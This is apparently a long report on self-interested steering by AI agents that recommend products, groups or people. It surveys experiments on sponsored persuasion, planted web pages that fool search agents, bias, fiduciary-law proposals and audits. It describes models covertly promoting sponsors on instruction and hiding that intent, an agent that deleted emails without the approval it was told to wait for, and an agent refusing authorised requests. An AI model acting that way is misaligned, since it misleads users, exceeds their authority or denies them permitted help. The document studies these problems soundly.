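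Small technical choices could distort the results further. In an early version of the replication, the judge ran out of space for a verdict because of its hidden reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 4.7%. In another version, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, and the judge counted the word "Sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. In the final version, the table request had nearly the same effect under all three judges.

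The results for payday lenders look worse in the replication than in the original. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. But here the researchers searched for keywords, including "payday loan", and didn't exclude negative mentions, so a reply that warned against such loans would also count. They inspected 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, because even if all 30 were counted correctly, the error rate could still be nearly 10%.

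### Whether people notice and whether labels help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how people respond to sponsored recommendations by asking 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

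Readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top picked a sponsored book 22% of the time. The rate was 27% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers, the rate rose to 61%.

In a further version, the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". With the labels, 55.5% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true effect of the labels could be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of readers choosing a sponsored book. The researchers ran the labelled version about three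 weeks later, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

Without labels, only 22% of readers reported any bias, although most of those who did could identify the promoted books. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 15% reported bias, and 41% still picked a sponsored book. An operator could therefore accept fewer sales to lower its risk of being caught.

The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the others less appealing. They added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly, while giving each sponsored book about 67 more words. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these tactics more, although the researchers didn't vary the tactics at random. An agent could play down a volunteer climbing club in the same way, without the club having a chance to reply.

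It is less clear that readers lost much. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps many books would have suited these readers equally well, or perhaps they couldn't judge a book they hadn't read. Someone who hasn't yet met the person her agent suggests is in the same position. Salvi and colleagues tested one short session with little at stake, so the 61% figure shouldn't be used to predict results for friendships or jobs.

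*Monetizing Intelligence* describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising disclosure on a product that users had asked for reduced their trust in the AI, because the AI seemed less neutral. If labels lower trust but change few choices, they give users little protection and give operators a reason to avoid them.

### Steering by outsiders

A business can also influence an agent without paying its operator, by planting favourable web pages for the agent to find. Luo and Chen (2026) report in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* that 12 models recommended invented brands in 13% to 74% of cases when the top three search results praised them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found rates between 0% and 31% for 13 models in areas such as health and law.

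Choosing a particular model gives less protection than either study alone suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled in half the cases in the first study but never in the second. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in the first study and the most easily fooled in the second. The studies used different topics and different kinds of planted material, and either difference could explain the reversal.

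Models were most vulnerable to planted pages when they knew little about the real options. Luo and Chen found an average rate of 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. Climbing groups are probably more like restaurants, since few people outside a city have written about its groups. The operator gains nothing from planted pages, so this isn't self-interested steering, and setting λ to zero wouldn't prevent it. But the user may still end up at the wrong club, and a gym with a marketing budget can plant pages more easily than volunteers can.

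### When models recommend people

Researchers have also tested whom models suggest when nobody has paid. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. The models usually named real scientists, but favoured senior and highly cited ones. Their lists also over-represented White scholars and under-represented Asian ones.

Users can change such lists, but doing so can make them less accurate. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, a follow-up with the same main title. When asked for a balanced list, the models gave a more diverse one, but fewer of the names matched real physicists in the records. Letting Gemini models search the web barely improved accuracy and made the lists less diverse. No setting improved both accuracy and how well the lists reflected the makeup of the field.

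The third study in the series comes closest to testing an agent that introduces people. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) had 43 models suggest professors to a doctoral student looking for an adviser or to a recruiter looking for staff. The user's role made almost no difference to the lists. This is worrying because a student needs someone with time to supervise her, while a recruiter needs someone willing to move. When asked for junior professors, the models often suggested people who were not junior.

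The user's country mattered more. Models gave users in Japan the most uniform lists and the most prominent scholars. The number of names requested also had a large effect. The share of real scholars who worked in the right field was about 30 percentage points lower when the user asked for five names instead of one, and 42 points lower when she asked for ten. Asking an agent for more options, which helps counter a sponsor's influence, may therefore bring in people who suit the user less well. An agent that searched a current directory might avoid this.

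Bias can also depend on the user's perceived identity. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander (2026) gave models personas that differed in race, gender identity or political views and found significant bias in 506 everyday decisions. An agent with this bias might send two newcomers with the same interests to different clubs because of their race.

All of these biases would remain without sponsorship (λ = 0), but they can make sponsorship harder to detect. If an operator's partners are mostly famous professors or large clubs, an agent that favours partners will produce much the same list as one that favours fame.

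### Testing a sponsored introduction

None of these experiments tested a sponsored introduction to a person or community, and no known published study has. Models would probably follow a sponsor's instruction when making introductions too, because nothing about their willingness to do so depended on flights. It is much less certain how often users would accept the suggestion. They can visit a group once and leave, which limits the harm, but they have no price to help them recognize that an option is poor value.

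A direct test would be simple to set up. Researchers could give a model descriptions of two climbing groups and a user's request, then tell it that one of the groups, chosen at random, is the operator's partner. Choosing at random would separate the effect of sponsorship from the model's tendency to recommend large or well-known clubs. By making the partner group gradually less suitable, they could find the point at which the model recommends it half the time. If the partner is worth 2 points less to the user at that point, λb is 2.

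Measuring those points would be the hard part. A flight's price is known in advance, but the researchers would need real newcomers to join the groups and report months later whether they had made friends.

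## Proposals to make the makers of AI agents fiduciaries

When researchers told language models to favour a sponsor, most of the models often did so, and many users did not notice. No US federal law specifically requires the operator of an AI agent to put the user's interests ahead of a sponsor's or its own. Several legal scholars and philosophers want to change this by making operators fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone in a relationship of trust, such as a client's lawyer, whom the law requires to put the other person's interests before their own. This core duty, called the duty of loyalty, also requires the fiduciary to avoid conflicts of interest.

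### From online platforms to AI assistants

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, popularised the idea of applying fiduciary duties to technology companies. He argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Uber should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because people depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them (Pozen, *Balkanization on Balkinization*, 2019). He called such companies "information fiduciaries". The Data Care Act would have written his theory into US law, but Congress never passed it.

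Balkin was mainly concerned with what companies do with personal data. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) focused in *AI loyalty* on what an assistant recommends and does. They proposed that designers remove clear conflicts of interest, tell users about any that remain, and disclose what the system optimises for. They also expected people to tell a trusted assistant more about themselves, which would help it connect them with others who share their interests.

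Aguirre and colleagues' main remedy is to change how the operator earns money. Its revenue should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what the assistant does, as when the assistant is included in the price of a phone. The operator then gains the same amount whichever candidate the assistant recommends, so its benefit can't affect the ranking. This works for a phone maker because finding a partner doesn't lead people to give up their phones. Aguirre and colleagues also suggest subscriptions, but these don't remove the conflict for a matchmaker, whose subscribers leave when they find a partner.

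### Four obligations for the companies behind an agent

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes a duty of loyalty for today's agents. The duty would bind both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent to users. The brief does not place the duty on the software, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages.

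They also doubt that courts would impose a fiduciary duty without new legislation. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires that the client be able to control the agent's actions directly. A user has no such control over the company that makes her AI agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, with at least four obligations.

Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue-sharing deals. A user looking for a climbing group would learn that a gym pays the company for new members. The requirement would not make a matchmaker disclose that it loses a subscriber whenever a couple succeeds, because that interest involves no other business.

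Companies would also have to stop their agents from steering users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. The brief gives the example of an AI travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. This obligation applies well to agents that recommend sponsored clubs, but less well when an operator gains from not introducing a lonely user to anyone, because there is no favoured partner to identify.

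The maker could use data collected through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this with the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty of loyalty if they trade shares using a client's confidential information, even if the client loses nothing. For professional introductions, this may be the most valuable of the four obligations. For instance, Boardy's venture fund could not use what a founder had revealed while seeking introductions to decide whether to back her rival.

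The data rule is harder to apply to matchmaking, because the agent has to use what one person says when deciding whether to suggest that person to someone else. Someone who asks for introductions presumably accepts this, but someone who connected her email only so the agent could manage her calendar has not agreed to it.

Lastly, the agent would need the user's approval before high-stakes actions, particularly those that are hard to reverse. A user can leave a climbing group after one evening, but she can't undo it if her agent tells a stranger about her divorce or tells a colleague that she is looking for another job. Approval does little to prevent steering, though, because the user sees the person the agent chose but not the people it passed over.

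### Which introductions the Stanford proposal would cover

Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe duties to patients and clients. A law limited to those sectors might cover an introduction to a therapist or a mortgage adviser. It might also cover introductions between founders and investors, since US securities law already regulates people who arrange investments for a percentage. It is less clear whether it would cover recruitment. It would almost certainly leave out dating and friendship at first, and existing rules for dating services deal with contracts and refunds more than loyalty.

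The proposed duty also applies only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. An agent that emails a climbing gym for her clearly meets this condition, but a chatbot that only names the gym may not, even though a sponsor could influence both in the same way.

It makes sense to start with health and finance, because mistakes there can do serious harm and lawmakers can adapt existing duties. But a user can't check whether her agent suggested the right friend the way a borrower can compare interest rates. The brief's legal model, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, protects US workplace pensions and treats a company as a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Congress could similarly apply the duty to any company whose agent chooses people or groups for a user to meet, whatever the sector.

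### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed duties that are not limited to particular sectors. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), on 21 July. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, 2026) and was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it.

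Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require large online platforms to admit users' agents on the same terms as users, and the agents to be loyal. The June text defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It could not use her data for advertising or profiling, and it would have to keep records of its actions and show them to her on request.

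Companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC, which could revoke their registration for violations. Users could not waive the duties by consenting. This is stricter than the Stanford proposal, which lets users consent to other uses of their data.

The June draft covers a user's "online interactions" as well as her purchases, so an agent that found her a group on Facebook or a contact on LinkedIn would probably owe her these duties. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the bill more narrowly, as a law about commerce that would leave platforms free to favour themselves in other areas. Boardy's network is far below the threshold, so the bill would not cover introductions made entirely within it. Most dating services are probably too small as well.

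The draft's wording also leaves a gap, because it forbids an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, but the company collects the referral fee, not the software. Courts would probably count the company's gain as the agent's, or rely on the rule about reasonable expectations. Naming the company in the bill would remove the doubt. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority.

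### A duty that arises from an agent's design

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that many developers have already taken on fiduciary duties through the way they design their assistants. A developer controls how the assistant behaves, and users come to rely on it over time but can't inspect its training or check whose interests it serves. Those facts alone don't create a fiduciary relationship, because employers have similar control over employees without being their fiduciaries.

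According to Lange, whether a developer is a fiduciary depends on whether there is an undertaking, meaning that one party leads another to believe it will act in their interest and the other reasonably relies on this. The developer doesn't have to sign anything. An assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user invites reliance, and fiduciary law can recognise this as an undertaking even if the terms of service deny it. The undertaking is stronger when the product offers companionship or sensitive advice, encourages people to reveal a lot, and is used for a long time.

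Lange's theory would cover more introductions than a law limited to health and finance. Muse, for example, invites trust because Mark Zuckerberg has promoted personal agents as a way to improve people's relationships. An AI matchmaker that interviews someone about past relationships also invites a lot of trust. LinkedIn's list of suggested contacts invites much less, and Lange doesn't extend his argument to online platforms in general. He mainly addresses how developers should organise themselves, so his theory doesn't guarantee users a remedy in court.

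Lange applies a rule from fiduciary law to conflicts of interest. The developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgement, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity.

An operator paid by climbing gyms could eliminate the conflict by refusing their money, or try to neutralise it by keeping payment data away from the ranking system and the people who design it. Lange also recommends independent reviews of training and records of how the developer made its decisions. Neutralising is harder when the developer trains the assistant to keep people engaged, because the commercial interest then shapes the model itself. If a companion app could not keep that interest out of its model, ceasing might mean no longer training its characters on how long users stay.

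The proposals differ most over steering that does little or no harm, as in the earlier example of the volunteer club and the less suitable gym that pays. The gym ranks first once λ, the operator weight, exceeds 0.4.

| What the operator does | Genasci Smith and colleagues | Senator Mark Warner, June draft | Lange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the payment at λ = 0.3, but the club still ranks first | Allowed if disclosed | Probably allowed | Breach |
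| Picks the paying group when two are equally good | Allowed if disclosed | Probably allowed | Breach |
| Counts the payment at λ = 0.5, so the gym ranks first | Breach if the loss is material | Breach | Breach |

Lange's column follows from his argument that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it does harm. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she personally profits from, which is a breach even if the venture succeeds. But he writes elsewhere that loyalty allows a commercial interest as long as it doesn't override the user's, which makes the first two rows less clear. A strict rule has a practical advantage for introductions, because nobody would have to prove that one group would have suited the user better than another.

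### Shareholders and the risk of complacency

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's theory in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Facebook's directors, for example, might have to choose between shareholders who want more advertising revenue and users who want less manipulation. Khan and Pozen expected shareholders to win unless legislation clearly put users first.

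Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that critics misread the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors who knowingly violated it could be personally liable, even if the violation made money. Tuch adds that asset managers owe their clients fiduciary duties while also having shareholders.

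Tuch's reply is convincing if a statute defines the duty, but less so if the duty is a vague standard, because directors could then choose the cheapest interpretation. Tuch accepts that supporters of the idea need to be more specific about what it would require.

Khan and Pozen also feared that calling platforms fiduciaries would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' size and their dependence on surveillance. This worry applies to introductions too, because a loyal agent that can search only Meta's groups will still miss a volunteer club with an old website. Lange treats his proposal as an addition to regulation and competition policy, which answers the objection in principle, but lawmakers may still decide that one new law is enough.

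### Vagueness and cost

A user's best interest is hard to define. Aguirre and colleagues ask which of the user's interests should count, and what should happen when they conflict with each other or harm someone else. They discuss computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that delays the UN secretary-general's plane because the user has booked dinner with the secretary-general at the same time as an anniversary dinner with his wife. They answer that the assistant should follow the user's own values but give some minimum weight to other people. An agent looking for a language partner for its user would need such a limit to keep it from pestering forty Spanish speakers.

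Loyalty could also become paternalism. A user might want to meet someone her agent rates as unsuitable, or join a club known mainly for its drinking. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a fiduciary agent should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. Such an agent could warn her about the club and still give her the address.

To apply a fiduciary duty, a court could ask whether the operator's benefit changed the ranking, without having to decide who would have been the user's best friend. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish clear disloyalty, such as making a worse choice for a kickback, from cases where the user's wishes were uncertain. Goodman warns that a plausible mistake about those wishes may be hard to tell from self-preferencing, so a court will sometimes need internal records or tests.

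Loyalty could also make agents more expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling, and to push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. Muse's cheaper subscription costs $240 a year. If the free version disappeared, a user who had been losing $100 a year because it steered her to worse choices would be $140 worse off after subscribing. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that loyal assistants might be most available to people who can pay for them.

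Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could complain about cost too, yet they operate under fiduciary duties. That shows the duties are workable, but many people can't afford a lawyer. A less restrictive rule might let operators collect the same fee from every gym, though volunteer clubs would still be at a disadvantage.

Companies may also say that their models are too complex for them to guarantee loyalty. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) answer that this would be an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. Their answer is persuasive for commissions, since an operator can delete an instruction to favour sponsors. It is harsher on companies whose models acquire preferences in training that nobody chose. The June draft asks companies for "reasonable measures", which would probably protect a company that tested for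 such preferences and corrected those it found.

### Who would notice a breach

A fiduciary duty has little effect if nobody can tell when an operator breaks it. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users usually can't tell when an agent is steering them, and that each user would lose too little to justify a lawsuit. They propose that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC and that agents carry digital credentials linking each action to the company responsible.

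Those measures would help when an agent deletes someone's emails or books an overpriced hotel. They would do less when it leaves a climbing club off a list, because the user would see no sign of a problem. Like Muse's log, the records in Warner's draft cover only the actions an agent took. They would reveal steering only if they also showed which candidates the agent considered and how it scored them.

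Large fines could partly make up for rare detection. An operator that expects to gain g from steering one user will be deterred only if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that a regulator catches it and F is the fine for that user. If a gym pays the operator $45 for a new member and the FTC catches one case in a hundred, the fine must exceed $4,500. Warner's draft would help here by having the FTC treat each affected user as a separate violation. But Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss FTC commissioners, so enforcement may depend on politics.

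The draft would also let independent bodies certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply unless shown otherwise. No certifier could earn most of its revenue from a single provider. But a certifier could still have five clients that each paid a fifth of its revenue, and it could lose that fifth whenever it denied one of them certification. Certification therefore needs credible tests of loyalty as well as formally independent certifiers.

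### When both people use the same operator

An operator that takes no outside payments can still face a conflict between two of its own users. Lange leaves this case for later work, but estate agents and recruiters have long dealt with it. Most US states allow an estate agent to represent both the buyer and the seller if both consent, although Florida and Colorado ban this dual agency for home sales. Owens and Law overstate the restriction when they write that an estate agent can't represent both sides.

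The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, also permits dual agency with informed consent. The agent can't give either client undivided loyalty, but it must deal fairly with both and tell each of them facts that would affect their decision, unless disclosure would breach a duty to the other.

An operator whose agents represent both sides of a salary negotiation cannot be fully loyal to both. Suppose a job seeker would accept $90,000, an employer would pay up to $105,000, and both have told their agents so. Full loyalty would require the operator to get her $105,000 while hiring her for the employer at $90,000. The operator could settle on the midpoint, $97,500, but then both sides have a reason to mislead it. If she says her minimum is $100,000, the midpoint rises to $102,500. If the employer also claims a maximum of $95,000,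 the agents find no possible deal, though one would have benefited both. It is safer for the operator to make the introduction, keep both figures secret and let the two sides negotiate themselves.

Giving each user a separate agent doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* (2016), two salespeople from the same brokerage represented the buyer and seller of a house. The California Supreme Court held that the seller's salesperson owed the buyer the same duties as the brokerage did, including a duty to investigate and disclose facts that affected the value of the house. By analogy, an AI company could owe duties to both users even if their agents ran on separate machines. Software can keep the two users' secrets apart more reliably than colleagues in an office can. But both agents still work for the same company, which has an incentive to close the deal if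 it earns a success fee.

Dating involves no salary negotiation, but confidentiality can still create a conflict. Suppose a man tells his agent that he is married, and the same operator is about to introduce him to a woman who wants a husband. She would want to know, but he expects the agent to keep it secret. The operator could ask all users beforehand which facts it may share, and refuse to introduce anyone who won't disclose something this important.

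Users can also compete for the same person. If two women would both like to practise with a Spanish speaker who has one free evening, an agent can't secure him for both. Estate agents face a milder version when two clients want the same house, and Washington State's law provides that showing it to both is not in itself disloyal. An operator could follow a rule that it announces in advance and that ignores its own profit. For example, it could add the value of each pairing to both people:

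score = u₁ + u₂

If the first woman would value the evening at 10 and the Spanish speaker would value her company at 2, the total is 12. If the figures for the second woman are 7 and 8, the total is 15, so the operator suggests the second woman. The first woman loses the introduction she wanted most, but the Spanish speaker would probably have declined it. Dual agency is less troubling here than in the salary case because both people must agree to the introduction.

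Warner's draft doesn't clearly address any of this. Agency law allows dual agency because clients can consent to it, but the draft's duties apply regardless of consent. A job seeker who received $97,500 could argue that the operator earned its fee at her expense. Congress would have to write a specific rule for agents that serve both sides.

### What disclosure can do

Disclosure is the cheapest alternative to a fiduciary duty. Its supporters want to leave the choice with users, who may accept a biased agent because it is free. The evidence on whether people can use such information well is discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could inspect the jars closely.

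Advisers suggested about $16 on average when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more if the estimate was high, and about $24 when they also had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised settled on a figure about a quarter below the suggestion after disclosure, compared with a sixth below when they didn't know of the conflict. The larger discount didn't offset the extra exaggeration, so the people being advised made higher estimates and earned less than they did without disclosure.

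The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount the advice, or because they feel that a warning has made exaggeration fair. The moral explanation may not apply to software, but the strategic one could apply to an operator that raised λ after finding that labels reduced its sales. The experiment with sponsored books, in which labels made little difference, also suggests that disclosure is weak protection.

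Aguirre and colleagues add that companies tend to bury disclosures in terms of service or show so many that people dismiss them. Disclosures still help journalists, regulators and rival companies, who have more time to study them than someone looking for a Spanish partner, so disclosure is worth keeping as one obligation among several, as Genasci Smith and colleagues do.

### Rival agents and agents that users run

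Supporters of competition would rather let people leave a disloyal agent than have a court define loyalty. Goodman traces this approach to earlier rules for telephones. In 1968 the US communications regulator required telephone companies to let customers attach their own devices to the network, and a 1996 law let customers keep their numbers when they changed companies. Senator Mark Warner's bill would apply the same idea to agents. According to his summary (2026), people could change agents and still have access to certain platforms and communities.

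This could help with introductions, because an independent agent could search Facebook's groups without sharing Facebook's interest in their growth. But the draft gives an agent no more access than its user has, so it couldn't read a private group before the user joined. Competition also depends on users noticing poor introductions. In the slot-machine experiment on dating, people were not noticeably more likely to quit when an algorithm worked against them.

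A user could avoid the operator by running an agent on her own computer. No company would then add a sponsor to the agent's instructions, though the model could still have biases from its training. She would also be responsible for the agent's mistakes. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a Meta AI security researcher whose agent, the open-source OpenClaw, deleted emails in February 2026 although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for approval. Under Warner's June draft, someone who ran her own agent would count as its provider and have to register with the FTC before using it on a large platform. That seems a heavy burden when the provider and the user are the same person and so have little conflict of interest.

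A non-profit operator could offer a compromise, because it has less reason to sell introductions. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, is developing agents of this kind. *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* describes how it would combine the software with an organisation whose rules put consumers first. A non-profit operator would still need a way to find people outside the large companies' networks.

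### Existing consumer and platform law

Some existing laws could apply. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect how much people trust an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think hidden self-preferencing could support a claim of unfairness. But the 2024 FTC cases on AI that they describe concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", not whom or what an agent recommended.

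The European Union has more specific rules. Its consumer law bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking. Its Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms, those the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, from ranking their own services above similar ones. The act's list of services includes virtual assistants, so it could apply to an agent that favoured its operator's own groups. It would not cover a small matchmaker, or stop a gatekeeper from favouring an unrelated gym that paid it. Goodman also notes that the EU has struggled to enforce the act's interoperability rules against Apple and Meta.

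The Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 on problems including manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text before it becomes law. Rules on addictive design could restrain a companion app that pressures users to stay. The law might also protect someone whose agent never suggests meeting other people, depending on how it defines unfair personalisation.

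## Audits that could detect self-interested steering

Researchers have tested online shops, a voice assistant and estate agents for favouritism for years, and similar audits could reveal when AI agents introduce people in ways that serve the operator over the user. Outsiders never see how an agent would have ranked people if the operator had no stake in the result, so an audit needs a substitute for that neutral ranking.

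### Whether Amazon ranks its own brands higher

*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) compared Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, with similar products from other sellers. The researchers recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. The data covered 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, those brands ranked 33rd on average and other products 43rd.

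That gap doesn't prove favouritism, because Amazon's brands were also cheaper and had more reviews. The researchers compared products within the same search and controlled for price, ratings, delivery, stock and how closely the product's title matched the search. Amazon's brands still ranked about 3.8 positions higher than similar products, compared with 6.2 without these controls. Paying for a sponsored position raised a product by about 6.6 positions, so the advantage of being an Amazon brand was nearly 60% as large, though other versions of the analysis put it as low as 30%. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the result.

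The researchers could control only for what they could see, but Amazon also knows how often shoppers click on and buy each product. If people buy Amazon's batteries more often than the price and reviews would predict, a ranking designed only to serve shoppers would also place them higher. For this reason, Waldfogel (2024) warns that such comparisons may not be convincing evidence of bias. The choice of controls may matter a great deal. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, which controlled only for rudimentary product characteristics, found a 24-position advantage for Amazon's products across more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites.

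Auditors can partly avoid this problem by looking at what happens after the ranking. Suppose products in tenth place usually sell 50 units a week, but the shop's own products in tenth place sell only 35. The shop has apparently ranked its own weaker products too high. For introductions, an auditor could check how many users are still in a group six months after the agent ranked it first. If 30% stay in volunteer clubs and 20% stay in gyms that pay the operator, the operator has probably set a lower standard for the gyms.

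Favouritism doesn't always hurt customers. A later experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), used the browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers and random products from others. The researchers estimated from shoppers' choices that moving Amazon's brands down to the positions their visible characteristics justified would have left shoppers slightly worse off, because some people particularly like those brands. The study followed shoppers for eight weeks, so it couldn't capture slower effects, such as rival sellers leaving the market. Fradkin joined Amazon shortly after the researchers finished the work.

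Neither study could detect a product that Amazon had left out of the results altogether. The 2023 study compared only products that Amazon displayed, and the other could hide only brands that shoppers would otherwise have seen.

### Alexa's choice of a single product

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is closer to an introducing agent because it usually offers one option. For *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues used synthetic speech to ask an Amazon Echo speaker in India to buy 1,000 different things, and searched for each on Amazon's website at the same moment from the same account. In 68% of cases, the website ranked at least one other product above the one Alexa had added to the basket, not counting advertisements.

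Alexa's explanations were also misleading. It described 251 of its choices as "a top result", but only 19% of these came first on the website, and 66 weren't on the first page. Most of the 100 shoppers in a survey took the phrase to mean the first result.

The researchers also asked these shoppers to choose between Alexa's product and the website's first result for 30 searches where the two differed. The shoppers preferred the website's product 73% of the time. This suggests that the difference mattered to customers, although they saw only titles, prices and ratings. Alexa may have given more weight to something else, such as fast delivery.

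Dash and colleagues didn't test whether Alexa's choices earned Amazon more money, so their audit can't establish a motive. The website was also an imperfect standard, because Amazon might favour its own interests there too. An auditor could similarly compare the one climbing group an agent suggests with the ten it lists on request. A mismatch would be a good reason to investigate, but an operator that applied the same bias to both answers would still pass the audit.

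### Paired testing in housing

In paired testing, two people who differ in one trait make the same request, and researchers compare the responses. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has used the method to measure racial discrimination about once a decade since 1977.

The fourth of these studies, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a black, Hispanic or Asian tester asked about the same advertised home. The two were the same gender and about the same age, and both claimed to be well qualified to rent or buy the home. They separately recorded every home the agent mentioned or showed them.

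Housing agents rarely refused to meet minority testers, but they told black homebuyers about 17.0% fewer homes than equally qualified white buyers and showed them 17.7% fewer. They told black renters about 11.4% fewer homes than white renters. Someone house-hunting alone would have met a polite agent with several homes to offer, and only comparing testers' experiences revealed that some homes had been left out. This makes the method promising for auditing the introductions that AI agents make.

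A single pair of testers proves little, because in about half of the visits to rental agents one tester heard about more homes than the other, sometimes by chance. Turner and colleagues therefore subtracted the number of pairs that favoured the minority tester from the number that favoured the white tester. If white testers did better in 30 of 100 pairs and minority testers in 20, the net difference would be 10 pairs. This estimate is cautious because the subtraction removes random differences and may also remove some deliberate favouritism towards minorities.

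Paired tests leave out discrimination in advertising, mortgages and lease negotiations. They may also understate the discrimination a typical applicant faces, because every tester appears well qualified. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross) describes considerable debate over how much the tests miss. The results also don't explain why a housing agent treated two people differently. The agent might be prejudiced, or might be guessing which homes a client would like.

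Language models are easier to test this way than people are. *Prestige over merit* (2025) repeatedly gave GPT-4o mini the same manuscript to review while changing the author's name, university and field, and collected 402,500 replies. A human reviewer would remember the manuscript, but the model had no memory of earlier sessions. Personal agents often remember, so an auditor would need to reset the agent or open a new account before each trial.

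### The Loyal Agents evaluation

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, tested loyalty directly with 47 written scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini contractual duties to the user and limits on what it could spend and where.

Seven scorers apply fixed rules. One checks whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a purchase, and another checks whether a seller's payment influenced the recommendation. A language model, GPT-4o, then judges whether the whole reply matches a description of what a loyal agent should do.

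GPT-4o mini passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer replies (82.5%) and all seven business replies. In the seven consumer replies that failed, the agent refused something the user had authorised. For example, it told a hungry user who asked for a restaurant that it could deal only with approved vendors. An agent this cautious might also refuse to suggest a climbing group, which would avoid steering the user but would not help them.

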